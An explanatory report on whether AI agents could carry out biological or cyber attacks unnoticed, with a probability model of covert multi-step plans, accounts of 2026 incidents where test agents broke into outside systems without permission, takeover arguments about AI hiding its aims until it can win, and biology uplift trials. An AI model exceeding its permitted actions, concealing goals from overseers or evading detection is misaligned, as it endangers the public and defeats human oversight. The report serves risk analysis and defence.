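# Can AI systems carry out biological or cyber attacks unnoticed? Practical limits and how they are tested

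## What a covert AI-run attack would involve, and who might notice it

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, find security flaws in it, explain laboratory methods and work through long jobs without a person directing each step. These abilities are useful in engineering and medicine, but they could also help somebody break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. Governments and AI companies now test whether models could help with such attacks. Most of these tests measure what a model can do, not whether anybody would notice it. Detection can sometimes decide whether an attack succeeds, because people can stop an attack that they spot early enough.

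A *covert plan* is a harmful plan that can succeed only if nobody who could stop it notices in time. How long the secrecy must last depends on the attack. A ransomware gang needs it only until the victim's files are locked, because the gang then reveals itself to demand payment. A spy needs it for as long as the spying lasts. Biological attackers need it until the release and benefit from it afterwards, because doctors and health officials can't respond to an outbreak until they recognise it.

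Until recently, an AI system running such a plan by itself was mostly hypothetical. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, said that nobody had reported an AI system conducting a real cyberattack from start to finish. That July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

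### Misuse and unsanctioned action

*Misuse* is harmful use of an AI system directed by a person. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and left to act over many steps. An *unsanctioned action* is something an AI agent does that nobody asked for or permitted. Misuse and unsanctioned actions need different defences, though news coverage often calls both "AI attacks".

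Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system, which takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. The reason for the division is practical. A company can refuse a malicious customer or close the account, but neither measure stops an agent that the company itself is running. The two can also combine, as in the paper's example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself outside the company's control.

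Remedies for one problem can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making models follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques that avoid this are possible in principle. A model that does exactly what its user wants is safer when the user means well, but it will also help a user who wants to cause harm.

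"Unsanctioned action" is a deliberately modest term, because it means only that nobody permitted the action. DeepMind's definition of misalignment depends on what the system knows, which can be very hard to establish. In July 2026, agents in a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says investigators could not yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they took it for a fictional exercise. It was much easier to establish whether anyone had permitted the actions.

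The incidents of 2026 also show why people confuse the two cases. Humans had told the agents to hack a practice target, in a test set up to bring out hacking skill, but nobody told them to attack an outside company. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, stresses that no human directed the intrusion at Hugging Face. The intrusion was therefore unsanctioned, even though people had supplied the goal and much of the opportunity.

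### The stages of an attack

Nearly any attack passes through the same broad stages. Somebody plans it, gets the necessary access or materials, and carries it out, after which the effect may or may not follow. Security specialists describe cyberattacks in similar terms. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers look for targets and weaknesses, develop and deploy the means to exploit them, and keep their access long enough to steal or destroy what they came for. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a "biorisk chain" in which a person starts with an intention and an idea, turns the idea into data, and then has to turn the data into living material that somebody tests and releases.

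Unlike a cyber attack, a biological attack requires that step from data to living material. Someone has to do laboratory work with equipment and supplies, and much of the skill involved is practical and normally learned in the lab. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They concluded that language models posed no immediate biological risk, but they relied on studies of models that are now several generations old, so their conclusion should not be applied to current ones. The need for physical work remains.

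Experts disagree about how much protection the need for hands-on laboratory work gives. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues surveyed think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hinder novices. Others answer that models now supply part of the missing skill, and they can point to a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. AI agents can also operate some laboratory equipment, so the distinction between giving advice and doing physical work is less clear than it was. For now, though, most of what a model contributes to biology needs a person to carry it out.

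A cyberattack has no such step. The target and the tools are both software, so an agent with a network connection can carry out its plan directly by issuing commands. It learns within seconds whether a command worked and can try something else if it didn't. Every stage can therefore be digital, with no person involved after the first instruction. The attack may still be difficult, because a long sequence has many places to go wrong, and it may be noticed, because computers record a lot of what happens on them.

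### Who might notice

The AI company is often the first in a position to notice an attack, because a person's request for a model's help reaches the company's servers before anything has happened in the world. Companies check how their own models are being used, which is called *provider monitoring*. They rely heavily on *classifiers*, separate models that flag or block dangerous requests or outputs. A company can also act on what it finds. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malicious software that queries an AI service while it runs, and that the service's owner can disrupt by suspending the attacker's account.

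A security engineer checking an employer's network and a virologist doing honest research ask many of the questions an attacker would, so the company has to guess at a user's purpose from the words alone. It can also monitor only its own service. An *open-weight model* is one whose files are public, so anyone can run it without the developer watching. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, adds that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and that the developer cannot repair weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. The report put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders some warning of what people will soon be able to do with unmonitored models.

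When an agent acts on its own, the company or tester running it is, in theory, much better placed to notice an attack. It can keep a record of every command. It may also have the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, which can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But these records help only if someone is checking them. In July 2026, AISI had the records of its agents' work, but the alarm came from general network security, which flagged odd traffic after the fact.

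Suppliers and laboratories see the physical side of a biological plan, such as an order, a new customer, or equipment used in an unexpected way. Rules for managing biological risk concentrate on these points, through security at facilities and monitoring of certain materials and techniques. A supplier cannot see the conversation that led to an order and must judge that order among many legitimate ones. The nearest equivalent in computing is a business whose services an attack passes through. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, helped remove what AISI's agents had left there, but only after AISI reported the problem.

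The target's own defenders watch logins, network traffic and data leaving the organisation, and there are good figures on how well they detect intruders. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before detection, or 122 days in espionage cases. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier, and learned of the intrusion from somebody else in the rest. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, but some intruders have stayed for almost 400, and by then nobody can reconstruct how they got in.

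These figures come close to measuring *detection lag*, the time between the start of harmful activity and its recognition by someone able to stop it. They probably understate it, because Mandiant counts from when the intruder gets in, which leaves out the preparation, and its median excludes intrusions that nobody discovers. The figures also come from a year in which, by Kutscher's account, most successful break-ins still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures, so they are more useful as a baseline for conventional attackers than as a forecast for AI agents.

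Police and health authorities tend to get involved later. Police usually rely on a report from someone else, such as a supplier or a victim, but they can then search premises and make arrests, which private companies cannot do. Health authorities see patients and test samples, so by the time an unusual cluster of illness reaches them, the attack has already happened and they can only limit the harm.

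Bystanders who have no duty to watch for attacks sometimes notice them too. When one of AISI's agents tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, a human maintainer read the submission and rejected it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment made for such material. AISI concluded that in several instances the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

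### Where the evidence comes from

Much of our knowledge of these dangers comes from *capability evaluations*, tests of what a model can do, which testers usually run with the model's safeguards reduced or removed. The simplest are question benchmarks. AISI has private sets of more than 280 open questions each in biology and in chemistry, on which people with doctorates score roughly 40 to 50%. Models overtook the biologists in 2024. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat with each new model, but a good score shows only knowledge, and an attack requires more than that. Scores can be too high if the questions have leaked into a model's training data. They are also a poor guide to performance in other settings. Bengio and colleagues mention a system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for school pupils but solved nothing in a professional one.

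Many testers now measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, though a model may finish much faster. On AISI's cyber tasks, the time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and later models have gone well beyond that.

Controlled trials measure *uplift*, the gain in people's performance from having AI help, by comparing them with a group without it. Peppin and colleagues describe an early exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how one might plan a biological attack. No group worked with the internet alone, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. A later study by the research organisation RAND included such a group and found no significant difference, but with 45 participants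 it could easily have missed a modest one. Trials are also slow, and models improve while researchers are still writing up the results. Because rehearsing a real attack would be illegal and dangerous, biological trials use harmless substitute tasks, and readers have to judge how well success at those would carry over.

Testers can get closer to reality with computer attacks. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. AISI hides short pieces of text at successive points in such a network, and the pieces an agent retrieves show how far it got. A range tests whether a model can string many steps together, which no list of questions can do. It is a much weaker test of whether an attack would be detected, unless the designers include defenders who watch the network and respond as a real company's staff would.

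Reports of real attacks, published by AI companies and security firms, are more realistic than tests, but they cover only the attacks that somebody caught. They are also incomplete, because the AI company can read an attacker's requests but does not always learn what happened afterward, while the victim sees the damage but can seldom tell whether a model was involved. Bengio and colleagues warn that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect help from AI or simply better detection.

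Incident investigations give the most detail, because the organisation that ran the agent can read back through everything it did. They can also cover many transcripts. After four incidents in its own cyber evaluations, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had Claude review 9.2 million test transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is fairly strong evidence about those transcripts, though a Claude model was checking the work of Claude models. Investigations cannot show how often such incidents happen in the outside world, because AISI saw few events, under unusual conditions, and would not say how likely they were elsewhere.

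### Why testers remove safeguards

Testing a model for dangerous abilities without its safeguards helps show what it is able to do. If a model with its safeguards on produces nothing harmful, the tester cannot tell whether it was unable to help or merely refused, and refusals can be bypassed. AISI reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the effort ranged from ten minutes of expert time for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. Someone who gets past them obtains answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. OpenAI therefore runs cyber evaluations without the classifiers that protect its public products, to estimate the most its models can do, and Anthropic describes the practice as standard.

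Besides switching off a model's filters, testers need to draw out its full ability, for instance by giving it better tools or clearer instructions. This is called *elicitation*. AISI spent two weeks on it with one leading model and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points, without changing the model itself. Elicitation matters most for an *inability argument*, the claim that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing. A model's failure on a test supports that claim only to the extent that the testers tried hard to make it succeed.

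The drawback is that the results describe a model ordinary customers never use, so they do not directly measure the risk from the public product. The tests are also risky. When agents at OpenAI and AISI reached real systems in July 2026, their testers had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

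## Why secret plans with many steps often fail, and when they do not

Any step of a covert plan may fail, or somebody may notice it and stop the rest. Even small risks add up over many steps, which is the main reason to expect elaborate secret attacks to fail, whether people or AI systems carry them out. If each step has a 95% chance of working, an attacker who gets one try at each will complete twenty in a row only 36% of the time, even if nobody is watching. But if nobody notices a failed step, the attacker can often try it again, which greatly improves the odds.

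### The arithmetic of a long plan

Let p be the chance that an attempt at a step works, d the chance that somebody notices the attempt and stops the plan, and n the number of steps. Assume for now that people are as likely to notice an attempt that works as one that fails. An attacker who gets only one try at each step needs every attempt both to work and to go unseen. The chance of that is p(1 − d) for one step, so for the whole plan it is

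(p(1 − d))ⁿ

For a plan of 20 steps, with p at 95% and d at 2%, this gives about 24%.

Now suppose the attacker can repeat a failed step as often as necessary, at no cost, until it works or somebody notices. An attempt may work unseen, with probability p(1 − d), or somebody may notice it, with probability d. If neither happens, the attempt has failed unseen and the attacker simply tries again. The chance that an attempt settles the matter one way or the other is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), so the plan succeeds with probability

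(p(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)))ⁿ

With the same numbers, that comes to 65%. The table gives the results for a 20-step plan under a few other assumptions.

| Chance that an attempt works (p) | Chance that somebody notices and stops the plan (d) | Success with one try per step | Success with free retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 24% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 13% | 34% |
| 50% | 2% | less than one in a million | 45% |
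| 100% | 2% | 67% | 67% |

If an attacker gets only one try per step, success depends almost entirely on skill, and an attacker who fails half the time has almost no chance of completing the plan. If failed steps can be retried freely, that same attacker succeeds 45% of the time, which is better than a skilled attacker does against defenders who notice 5% of attempts. The less skilled attacker needs about 40 attempts to complete the plan and the skilled one about 21, but the extra attempts matter only because each is another chance for somebody to notice.

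Once an attacker can retry failed steps unseen, how often defenders notice attempts matters most. Raising d from 2% to 5% cuts the skilled attacker's chance of completing the plan from 65% to 34%. To get the same result by making the steps harder, defenders would have to lower the attacker's success rate on each step from 95% to about 37%. If defenders never notice anything, an attacker with any chance of completing each step will eventually succeed.

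The same arithmetic makes some test results less reassuring. If an attacker can keep trying and nobody is likely to see the failures, a 50% failure rate at one step doesn't support the argument that the model is unable to carry out the attack.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody has measured p or d for a real covert plan, so the percentages are only illustrations. The formulas also treat the steps as independent, but in practice the same strengths and weaknesses carry over from one step to the next. Suppose half of all targets never notice anything and the other half notice 4% of attempts. The average is still 2%, but the skilled attacker with retries now succeeds 71% of the time, because nothing stops the plan at the targets that never notice. Dependence between steps and retries can also hurt the attacker, since someone who fails a step for lack of a skill will probably keep failing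 it.

An agent attacking a computer network can retry a failed step with almost no loss of time or resources, but a failed laboratory experiment uses up time and supplies and may injure the person doing it. The one-try figure could therefore be more accurate for some biological steps.

Failures may also be easier to notice than successes, since a crashed program or a laboratory accident attracts attention. If people notice only failures, and only 2% of those, an attacker who can retry failed steps and succeeds on 95% of attempts completes the 20-step plan unnoticed 98% of the time. An attacker who succeeds on half of attempts does so 67% of the time. Better AI models would then also be harder to catch, because they would make fewer of the mistakes that give attackers away.

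An AI system can also run as many copies at once. If ten plans each had a 24% chance of success and were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded. But plans carried out by ten copies of the same model, using the same methods, are unlikely to be independent. If catching one copy leads defenders to the others, each extra copy increases the risk that the whole effort is discovered.

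Finally, d counts only detections that stop a plan. If a system raises an alarm on 20% of attempts but people act on only one alarm in ten, d is 2%. In 2026, people failed to act on some alarms about test agents. Even when everyone can see that something is wrong, they may not know what to stop. In the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who was responsible.

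### Whether early failures would serve as a warning

These questions matter most in the long-running dispute over whether an AI system could turn against humanity. One side expects weaker systems to attempt harm and fail visibly well before a stronger one could succeed, and expects people to respond in time. The other side thinks a capable system would wait until it was likely to win, and that people might ignore any warnings.

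The most detailed argument that such plans are difficult comes from *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They looked at nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate overheating of the planet, and asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try.

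RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not tell whether extinction from a pandemic was likely, but could not rule it out, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They judged that overheating the planet could in principle kill everyone, though they were unsure what part AI would play. That scenario depends heavily on secrecy, because someone would have to hide industrial production on a huge scale, and its effects, from the rest of the world.

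Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would have to meet four requirements to cause human extinction. It would need to have that aim, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running once there were no people left to maintain it. Vermeer called every scenario "immensely challenging", but also thought it plausible that somebody could build a system that met all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

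Like the steps in the calculation, the four requirements must all be met for the plan to succeed, but the team did not estimate their probabilities. The requirements may also become easier to meet. The report's pandemic scenario requires either human helpers or generally capable robots, and another RAND paper warns that a software update might one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. An attack that killed thousands of people would need fewer steps and much less time in hiding than one that caused extinction, so the difficulty of killing everyone is weak evidence that a smaller attack would be difficult.

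The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, raised a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that an AI system would not need to kill everyone to take control, and that once in control it could kill the survivors at its own pace. As an example, it noted that the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after a bombing that killed 1,150. A commenter on the article replied that RAND had deliberately kept to a narrow question, and that the critics had given no concrete example of how an AI could do it.

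A takeover that needs only a show of force has fewer steps to hide. The surrender of the Netherlands doesn't show that such a takeover would be easy, because the country surrendered to an army that had already invaded. We can't tell much from the number of dead about what it took to build that army or how visible the preparations were.

The best-known case against expecting a warning is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since republished it. Yudkowsky argues that a system whose goals conflicted with human survival would try to convince its programmers that it was friendly until it was almost certain of winning. It would first consider a real attack only when it already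 expected to succeed, and testers working with weaker systems could at best imitate that moment, so good behaviour in earlier tests would prove little.

Yudkowsky writes that nobody could have a thousand failed tries at destroying all the world's AI chips, because people would notice. The sceptics reason the same way, but he expects a sufficiently capable system to succeed at its first real attempt, so there would be no failures to notice.

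Waiting also carries risks, however. A system has to hide its aims in every test, and its developer may retrain or replace it in the meantime. If testers had a 2% chance of detecting it each month, it would have a 62% chance of going undetected for two years. It would also have to judge its chances of success correctly, and with many systems in use, some might overestimate theirs and act too soon. The break-ins of July 2026 were early and visible, but they are weak evidence about a system hiding long-term aims, because they came from agents that people had given hacking tasks.

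In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in revolutions and civil wars can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. In his scenario, AI systems mostly behave well while their numbers and influence grow. People occasionally catch one stealing, lying or exploiting a security flaw, but the world keeps using AI.

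Karnofsky's argument requires AI systems of only roughly human ability, running in hundreds of millions of copies. He takes it as given that they want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate. The assumption that they can coordinate matters a great deal here, because so many copies would have to stay silent together. His comparison with revolutions also partly supports the other side. Russia's failed revolution of 1905 came twelve years before the successful one of 1917, so the Tsar's government had plenty of warning, although it fell anyway.

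Speed also matters. A respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* cites Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a catastrophe that happens quite quickly, and contrasts it with a gradual loss of human control. A quick catastrophe may leave little time to act on a warning. A gradual loss of control might not require secrecy if people handed over power openly and bit by bit, so a calculation about hidden steps would not apply.

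Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. But one assumption in the dispute can be checked against history: that failed attacks alert people who will stop the attackers.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was coming and eventually decided to hasten it. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek, a specialist in weapons proliferation, calls the group's biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. Much of what is known about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 CNAS report by Richard Danzig, Hidemi Yuki, Lloyd Hough and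 colleagues, who interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the group.

The group made its first biological attacks in early 1990, at several sites that included government buildings. The attacks apparently harmed nobody, and the authorities did not notice them. That autumn police arrested three of the group's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The group took the arrests to mean that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. According to Bleek, it did not revive the biological programme until 1992, so the police had delayed the programme by well over a year without knowing about it.

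The next major attempt, in the summer of 1993, was much easier to notice. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) reconstructed the events around the group's eight-storey building in Kameido, Tokyo. On 29 June, five residents complained of a foul smell. The next day there were 41 complaints, and officials asked to inspect the building, but the group refused. On 1 July, neighbours saw mist coming from the roof, and there were 118 complaints. Officials took photographs and collected a sample of fluid, which they refrigerated.

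Under pressure from residents, Asahara agreed on 2 July to stop and to vacate the building. When officials got inside two weeks later, the equipment was gone. Nobody tested the sample for biological agents at the time, and people largely forgot the episode. Police learned what had happened only after March 1995, more than twenty months later, and the public found out in May 1996. Laboratory tests of the sample began in 1999. That year, researchers also telephoned 39 medical facilities serving the area and found no sign that the attack had made anyone seriously ill with the disease the group had meant to spread.

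In one sense, people noticed this attempt almost at once and even stopped it. But they treated it as a nuisance, so the group could carry on with its plans. In the calculation, d, the chance that somebody would notice and stop the plan, was close to zero, even though the chance that neighbours would notice was close to 100%.

The group went on to use chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, writes that the group had learned of police raids planned to start on 20 March and attacked that morning to kill as many police officers as possible. The group attacked before the police could act, whereas the formulas assume that noticing a plan stops it.

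Weak laws were part of the problem. According to a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), the police had evidence that the group was producing chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Danzig and colleagues called the police pursuit "remarkably lax", but found that occasional police action, or merely the expectation of it, badly disrupted the group's weapons programmes. The group shelved them several times, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The formulas leave out the possibility that an attacker who fears discovery will stop to hide things or abandon work that nobody has found.

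Repeated failure did not discourage the group. Danzig called it "striking that they kept coming back to this". Bleek says the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened it, which suggests that an unpunished failure can make the next attempt more likely. Danzig and colleagues came to a similar view, and advised treating failures less as a comfort than as a warning of activity that could eventually succeed. The group did eventually succeed, but with different weapons. Its biological attacks never worked, and Bleek thinks that even if it had overcome the obstacle that most likely stopped it, it would have faced several others.

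Secrecy also hindered the group. Its leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which made the programmes easier to hide but cut the leaders off from people with the right skills. In the calculation p and d are separate numbers, but here keeping d low also kept p low. An AI model could ease that trade-off by supplying some of the missing expertise without involving another person who might talk. But using the model could expose the plan to an AI company, unless the attackers chose an open-weight one.

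Aum Shinrikyo was one unusual group from the 1990s, and much of its failure came from its own bungling, so the case cannot support a general estimate of how often such plots are detected. Hindsight also makes the clues look clearer than they were. Danzig and colleagues found the group's programmes hard to assess even years later, and thought that anyone with a partial view at the time would probably have drawn the wrong conclusions. Still, the case shows that a failed attack does not reliably lead to discovery, even when more than a hundred people complain about it on the same day.

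## Biology: what laboratory trials show about AI help

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders lacked skills that an AI model might now supply. Uplift trials in biology test to what extent models can supply such skills. These trials help estimate p, the chance in the earlier calculation that a step works. They provide almost no information about d, the chance that somebody notices and stops the plan, because the participants had nothing to hide.

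### Skill learned by doing

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist can often tell by looking that cells are unhealthy, and keeps samples free of contamination by habit. Written instructions may leave this knowledge out because the writer no longer has to think about it.

A model can outperform most specialists on biology questions without being able to teach laboratory skills. Experts write the questions and describe each problem in precise technical language. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. A beginner is also less likely than an expert to spot a mistake in the model's answer, and will probably follow the advice. Laboratory work goes on for days, so a mistake on Monday can spoil Thursday's result without leaving any sign of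 where the work went wrong.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defence, since the simplest kinds of misuse would need only basic skills. They also point out that the term "tacit knowledge" can cover any kind of laboratory know-how.

### The Active Site trial

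In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant work. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models.

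Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks, to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks represented skills needed to make a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring genetic material. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help, because the organisers blocked email and messaging. This restriction makes the trial relevant to covert plans, in which asking people for help risks exposure.

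The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI help had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives percentages for the individual tasks, on which the AI group did slightly better.

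| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the other group (P = 0.025). But the trial tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, so one significant result isn't strong evidence that AI helped.

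The consistency of the smaller differences is more persuasive. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely involve the same people.

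After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help might have slightly lowered a beginner's chances or doubled them, but a much larger benefit is unlikely.

### What a trial of this size could detect

Far fewer people finished the core tasks than the researchers had expected. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and 150 participants would have been enough to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (about 12% of the AI group finishing) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%).

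A standard calculation from the counts gives a similar result, with a 95% range for the difference between the groups of roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from mid-2025 models on these tasks, but it is too imprecise to show whether there is a small one.

The results also give a real example of steps that are not independent. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives about 2% for the AI group and 1% for the internet group, but the actual rates of completing all three were several times higher. One reason is that participants could attempt the virus task only after they succeeded at growing cells. Another is presumably that the same able or persistent people did well at several tasks. An attack might need only one such person, and five beginners completed all the core tasks in eight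 weeks using only the internet.

Carrying out a real plan would be harder than the trial in some ways. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, steps at which suppliers who screen orders might become suspicious, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real plan would be easier in another way, because attackers would not have to stop after eight weeks.

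### Why the models helped so little

Participants in the AI group sent the models 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

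A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of this. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells alone, although this was expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, which depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. A model could in principle have supplied that information, but the models' answers were often wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but those requests were correct about as often as the internet group's.

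In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis published in November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They also found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models gave better advice. This makes the trial weaker evidence about current models. Better models would make little difference if beginners failed because text can't teach a manual skill, but would remove some of the difficulty if they failed because the advice was wrong. Only another trial can show how much of the better advice beginners could use.

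### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave a more favourable result for AI, but very weak evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each person could make two attempts.

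Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A chemical test confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the other. The groups were small, and the final result differed by only one person. The researchers helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates are probably higher than beginners would achieve without that help.

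The pilot was more useful for showing how AI help goes wrong. In an early version, volunteers used a model with vision and speech. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none, and volunteers found its interruptions distracting. The later text-based model largely avoided such errors, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future studies should record exactly where people go wrong and put less emphasis on statistical significance. Those records would help explain a result, but companies and governments also need to know the size of a model's effect to decide whether it is dangerous.

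### Larger gains on the computer

AI help made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some sets. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The models were of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

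People with the internet alone got about 5% of the problems right, while people who also had AI got a little over 17%, so they still got most of them wrong. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is the ratio of the two groups' odds of a correct answer, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. The people with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Those experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores don't show experts at their best.

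On most of the problem sets, the best model working alone did better than the beginners who used models. The beginners evidently discarded good answers or failed to ask for them. AI gave no advantage on one set, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper in advance. Models may help beginners largely by finding and sorting information, which matters less when they already have the right document.

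*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field published in September, compares this result with Active Site's and suggests that AI may help beginners considerably more with digital (*in silico*) analysis than with physical work. That is a reasonable reading, but the two studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while Active Site's main measure required participants to complete three difficult tasks in a row. So few people did this that a modest gain on each task could easily have gone undetected.

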